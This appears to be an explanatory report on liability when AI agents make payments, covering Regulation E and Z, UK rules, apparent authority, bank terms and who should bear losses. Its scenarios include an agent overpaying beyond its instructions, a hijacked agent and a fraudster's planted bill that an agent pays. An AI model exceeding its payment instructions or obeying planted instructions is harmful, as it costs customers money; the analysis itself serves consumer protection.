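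| Outcome | The payment network accepted the payment at 09:32 |

If the agent pays under a standing limit, the approval entry should name that limit instead of recording that Rosa approved the payment. If she makes a payment herself, the log should record that no agent took part. Anyone who reads the log later can then tell what she did, what she approved and what she allowed in advance.

The bank's servers should write these entries, and the agent should be unable to change them. The servers should also record refusals. For each withdrawal of authority, they should record when Rosa reported it and when each server began to enforce it, because the bank's duties may change once it knows that an agent is no longer authorised.

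An approval in the log doesn't prove that Rosa read the confirmation. Recording how long it stayed on her screen would help the bank judge whether she did. If most customers approve £800 payments within a second, the bank needs to ask for confirmation less often or redesign the confirmation screen.

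## Deciding who bears a loss

Suppose an American customer wants an agent to pay an $80 phone bill, but the agent sends $800. A log can show the mistake but not who should pay for it, which depends partly on how the mistake happened.

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| A stranger took over the agent | A thief broke into the agent's service and made it send him $800 |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | It read the bill correctly but decided to pay ten months at once |
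| The agent misread its instructions | It took $80.00 for $800 |
| The provider's own agent acted on the wrong account | The bank's telephone agent took $800 from her account to pay another caller's bill |

### What Regulation E counts as unauthorised

Regulation E implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers electronic transfers from personal accounts. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit.

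If the customer gave someone her "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave. If she lends her brother her debit card to withdraw $80 and he withdraws $800, she bears the whole loss.

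For transfers that are unauthorised, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits what the customer can lose.

- If she reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning about it, she pays at most $50.
- If she reports it later, she pays at most $500.
- If an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, there is no limit on later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

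How much a customer owes also depends on when the thefts happen. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a customer who learns on Monday that a thief has her card but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she owes $500. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she owes $150, because only $50 of the first two days' losses counts against her.

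Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. A customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps the same protection, and no agreement with the bank can make her pay more for an unauthorised transfer. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper by the trade group Consumer Bankers Association, explains that the bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Most disputes about agents will therefore be about whether the transfer was unauthorised.

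### The $80 bill and the $800 payment

Suppose the customer gave the agent her online banking password, and it overpaid the phone company by $720. The bank can argue that the password is an access device, that she handed it over, and that the agent exceeded its authority, so she is in the same position as the woman who lent her brother a card. This argument applies whether the agent misread the bill or chose to pay in advance. The bank can also argue that she benefited, since the phone company now owes her $720 of service or a refund. Her quickest remedy is probably to ask the phone company for the money back.

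The customer can reply that the exclusion covers only a "person" to whom she gave access. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. But an unauthorised transfer also has to come from a person other than the customer. If the software isn't a person, the bank can say that she made the payment herself with a faulty tool. If she says that the company behind the agent made it, the bank can say that the exclusion applies, because the company is an organisation and she gave it her password.

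Her case could be stronger if she had given the agent a token limited to $80, because she would never have given it the means to pay $800, and the bank would have ignored a limit in its own credential. The lawyer Lande (2026) notes in *New Reg E Liability* that the errors for which a bank can be liable also include "incorrect" transfers. That description fits an $800 payment on an $80 token, but it is a poor fit if the bank was instructed to pay $800 and did exactly that.

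The customer might also argue that the agent's maker deceived her. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from the customer by fraud. According to the National Law Review, the CFPB confirmed in 2021 that this includes tricking a customer into sharing her account details. Lande asks whether a customer could claim that she shared her card details on the false premise that the agent wouldn't make absurd purchases. This argument would be stronger against someone offering a fake agent than against an honest company whose product fails, because the company hasn't obviously defrauded anyone.

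Notifying the bank protects her only against later payments. If she reports on Monday that the agent may no longer make payments, and on Tuesday it sends $300 to a stranger, she owes nothing for the $300 because the exclusion no longer protects the bank. Her report doesn't recover the earlier $720. She can give notice in person, by phone or in writing, or someone else can do it for her, but pressing "cancel" in the agent's own app doesn't notify the bank. A letter counts from when she posts it.

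### Hijacked agents and the bank's own mistakes

The customer has a much better case when a thief takes over her agent. She gave her password to the agent's company, not to the thief, he had no authority, and she gained nothing. Under the regulation's wording, the usual limits should apply. The main definition doesn't depend on how he obtained the access device. A bank might still contest the point, because the commentary's fraud example concerns someone who got the device from the customer, while this thief got it from a company she trusted.

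Payments caused by planted instructions are harder to classify. A fraudster can email a false bill that the agent then pays, without ever having the customer's password. The bank can say that the agent made the payment with access the customer had given it, while the customer can say that the fraudster made it by using the agent. Regulation E was written when there was no reason to choose between these descriptions, but the choice could decide who loses the money.

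In the fourth case, the transfer isn't unauthorised under Regulation E, because the definition excludes a bank's own transfers. Under the commentary, though, customers have no liability for erroneous or fraudulent transfers by a bank's employee. An AI agent isn't an employee, but a bank would struggle to argue that replacing its staff with software had made customers liable for its mistakes. A payment from the wrong account is also an incorrect transfer. As with Meta's account-recovery failure, only the company that ran the agent could have added the missing check.

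Regulation E doesn't cover the supplier's side of a utility account. If an energy supplier's agent puts the wrong customer on a new tariff, that customer's rights come from the supply contract and energy regulation.

### The British rule

British law gives more weight to how the customer looked after her password. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Rosa would pay at most £35 of the loss, but she could have to bear all of it if she acted fraudulently or failed, deliberately or through gross negligence, to keep her login details safe.

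If her agent paid £800 instead of £80, Rosa could argue that she never consented to £800, and a record that somebody used her password wouldn't necessarily prove that she did. Her bank would answer that she deliberately shared the password. Under the American rules, her carelessness wouldn't count against her, but handing over access would. The British rules have no exclusion worded that way, but under them sharing the password can count as a breach that disqualifies her from a refund.

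### Credit cards and apparent authority

In the United States, the test for whether a payment was unauthorised differs between credit and debit cards. Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the Consumer Bankers Association notes that this limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Debit cards fall under Regulation E, which mentions only actual authority in its definition of an unauthorised transfer.

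Actual authority comes from what a person tells her representative to do, while apparent authority comes from what she leads others to believe he may do. Suppose a café owner lets her assistant order coffee from a supplier for years, then privately tells him to stop. If he places another order and the supplier doesn't know about the change, she probably has to pay. The supplier's belief that he is authorised must be reasonable and result from something she did, so the assistant can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

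If a customer lets an AI agent place an $80 order at the same shop every month and always pays, the shop has reason to accept next month's order too. An order for $800 might give the shop reason to check. Lande imagines an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets. If the customer usually buys ten, the restaurant would find it hard to say that nothing seemed wrong. But if another agent runs the restaurant's till, there may be no person to notice the unusual order.

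Older disputes over human users suggest that courts will also consider whether the cardholder benefited from the arrangement. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his account. Because he had benefited, he could not claim that purchases on the account were unauthorised.

It is uncertain whether apparent authority applies to software. If an agent is only its user's instrument, the view Powell described, its acts are the user's whether or not apparent authority applies, but it doesn't owe her the duties that a human representative would. For example, an estate agent who takes a commission from the seller has to tell the buyer and get her consent. At the trade group's 2025 symposium, participants debated whether software that earns money by steering purchases has any such duty.

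### Contracts that two programs make

Most US states, though not New York, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person's review, which describes many AI agents. Under this law, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did.

Neither the phone company nor the customer can therefore dismiss an agreement just because software made it. The rule establishes that a contract can exist without human review, but it does not establish that the customer is bound by every term her agent accepted, including terms she had told it to refuse.

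| Rule | When the agent's act counts as the customer's | What is unsettled for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | The other side reasonably believed, because of her conduct, that the agent could act for her | Whether the rule covers software |
| Electronic-agent rule | Her program and another can form a contract with no human review | Whether it binds her beyond her instructions |
| Regulation E | She gave the agent access and hasn't told the bank to stop it | Whether she gave that access to a "person" |
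| Regulation Z | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card | Whether permission to shop covers the wrong purchase |

These rules govern different relationships, so they can produce different results for the same $800. A customer might owe a shop for goods her agent ordered even though her bank has to refund the payment. Or she might have no contract with the shop and still be unable to get a refund from her bank.

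### What card companies add

The major card networks promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, whereas federal law limits their liability to $50. The networks also give cardholders extra rights to reverse a charge. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the networks added these protections voluntarily and fund them through the fees that shops pay to accept cards.

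If someone hijacks a customer's agent, this promise could save her the last $50. It helps her less when the agent itself buys the wrong thing, because the network still has to decide whether the purchase was unauthorised. She may do better to dispute the charge on another ground, such as goods that never arrived. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

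An agent may choose a payment method that lacks these protections. Some technology companies are building new ways for agents to pay, including with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. These methods may cost shops less than card payments. An agent looking for the lowest price could save its user $2 but give up her right to dispute an $800 charge, so users should be able to restrict which payment methods their agents use.

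### The banks' new terms

*Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reported that by 22 October 2026 banks were rewriting their terms to ban agents. The changes in November concerned who pays for losses. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that Citi had made customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts, including what hackers do if a tool leaks their login details. PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed customers a similar warning. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. The banks said they wouldn't reverse an automated assistant's transactions, even mistaken ones. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo then updated its own terms.

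Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*, which takes effect on 14 January 2027, allows agents to connect only through a method that the bank has approved in writing. The bank has approved none so far. The terms leave existing connection methods unchanged and let the bank refuse any instruction it believes came from an agent. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Truist may treat the agent's instructions as her own, "subject to applicable law", until she changes her login details or tells the bank that the agent's authority has ended.

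For the $800 phone bill, this clause adds little to what Regulation E already allows. It is slightly more favourable to her because she can end the presumption by changing the password, while under the regulation she has to notify the bank. The clause is less clear about a hijacked agent. A thief's instructions might count as the agent's, but if the transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E, the regulation overrides the clause.

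Truist uses the same sentence for business customers, who have less legal protection. Regulation E protects only people with personal accounts, so a small firm whose agent pays $800 can't rely on the $50 limit. Who bears the loss depends mostly on the contract and state law. Anyone who keeps using Truist's online service after the new terms take effect accepts them, even without reading them.

Some banks' ordinary clauses on password sharing could also apply to agents. The digital banking agreement of First Citizens (2026), a different bank from Citizens, took effect on 17 November and forbids customers to share their login details. A customer who shares them is responsible for everything the other person does, even beyond the customer's instructions. This closely follows the federal exclusion. The agreement's next sentence treats all access with the customer's login details as authorised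 by the customer. Read literally, that would include access by a thief who stole them, but Regulation E doesn't let a bank impose such a term on a consumer.

The reported Citi term raises the same problem. A bank can remind customers that they bear the cost when their own agent overspends, since that is mostly the case under federal law already. But if a hacker's transfers are unauthorised, the commentary forbids any agreement that makes customers liable for them above the limits.

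Citi reportedly doesn't apply the extra liability to customers who use its own AI agents. This is defensible because Citi can test and correct its own software. The exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a competitor's, even if the competitor's agent makes fewer mistakes.

PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts. New York's financial regulator started earlier. In June, its acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, said it was working through how existing consumer protections should apply when agents make purchases, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*.

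### Who can prevent the loss

One way to assign a loss is to give it to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose that one agent payment in 10,000 sends $720 too much and nobody recovers the money. The expected loss is

$720 / 10,000 = 7.2 cents per payment.

The customer could check every payment. One of the confirmation screens that Hossain and colleagues tested took a median of 33 seconds. If each check takes that long and her time is worth $20 an hour, it costs her about 18 cents, more than twice what it could save her. If the agent's developer could catch 90% of these errors by comparing each payment with the bill, at a cost of 1 cent per payment, it would prevent an average of 6.5 cents of loss per payment. But if customers bear the losses, the developer gains nothing from spending that cent unless customers can tell which agents make fewer mistakes.

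The customer can set a $100 spending cap in a minute, and it would stop the $800 payment every month. A bank that lets her set a cap therefore has a stronger case for making her bear losses within the limit she chose.

Banks can fairly object to paying for every mistake. They didn't choose the agent, they often can't detect it, and the cost of refunds would fall on customers who never use agents. Some customers would also lie about what they had told their agents. A bank that has plainly forbidden agents can add that the customer took the risk knowingly. That argument is more convincing if the bank told the customer about the ban at login than if it only mentioned the ban in an agreement.

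Developers control the model, the checks around it and how the agent connects to the bank. A company that asks for customers' bank passwords has chosen a method that gives the bank no limit to enforce. At the November panel that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

Regulation E may already cover some agent developers. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), "financial institution" includes a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers, such as a bill-payment service. OBA's *Reg E FAQs* explains that a payment service is responsible under the regulation if it issues its own login, doesn't hold the customer's account and has no agreement with her bank. An agent that pays bills through its own app looks much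 like such a service. If a court agreed, the customer could bring her Regulation E claim to the developer, against whom she has much better arguments than against the bank.

Without that route, she would have to sue for a defective product or a broken contract to recover the $720. Participants in the trade group's symposium doubted that many people would do this over small sums, because legal costs can exceed the loss and the terms of most online tools restrict group claims.

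### Who holds the evidence

The customer knows what she asked the agent to do, but the only reliable record of her request may be in the developer's logs. The bank has a record of the payment but, as the panel discussed, may not see what the customer authorised. The law requires the bank to prove authorisation, yet the developer may have no duty to share that proof with the bank or the customer.

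A developer should therefore have to keep the customer's instruction and produce it in a dispute, or else bear the loss. If the agent paid $800 and the record shows "pay $80", the developer bears the extra $720, but if the customer typed $800, she bears it. The record also protects the developer against customers who lie about what they typed. Where the customer has signed a payment mandate or approved a limited token, the bank holds its own evidence and can settle the claim without asking the developer.

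A customer shouldn't have to work out which company failed before she gets a refund. Banks already run a dispute process, and the Consumer Bankers Association expects people to turn to them first when an agent goes wrong. For agents on an approved connection, the bank could refund the customer and then recover the money from the developer under a contract between them. The association suggests private rules that bind developers, shops and banks, as card network rules do now. Such rules would let its members avoid new legislation, but card networks have shown that they can also protect customers better than the law requires.

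| What went wrong | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The bank paid more than the token allowed | The bank |
| The agent departed from a clear instruction | The developer, after the bank has refunded the customer |
| A thief took over the agent's service | The developer, after the bank has refunded the customer |
| The agent did what the customer asked or approved | The customer |
| The provider's own agent used the wrong account | The provider |

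The rules in the second and third rows work only if the bank has a contract with a developer that can afford to pay. A bank could require insurance before it approves an agent. If a customer shares her password with an agent the bank never approved, the bank has no such contract and couldn't recover the money it refunded, so the developer should pay her directly. If she runs free software on her own computer, there may be no company to claim from, and she has taken on most of the developer's control. She should bear the losses her agent causes, but the ordinary limits should still apply to a thief's transfers.
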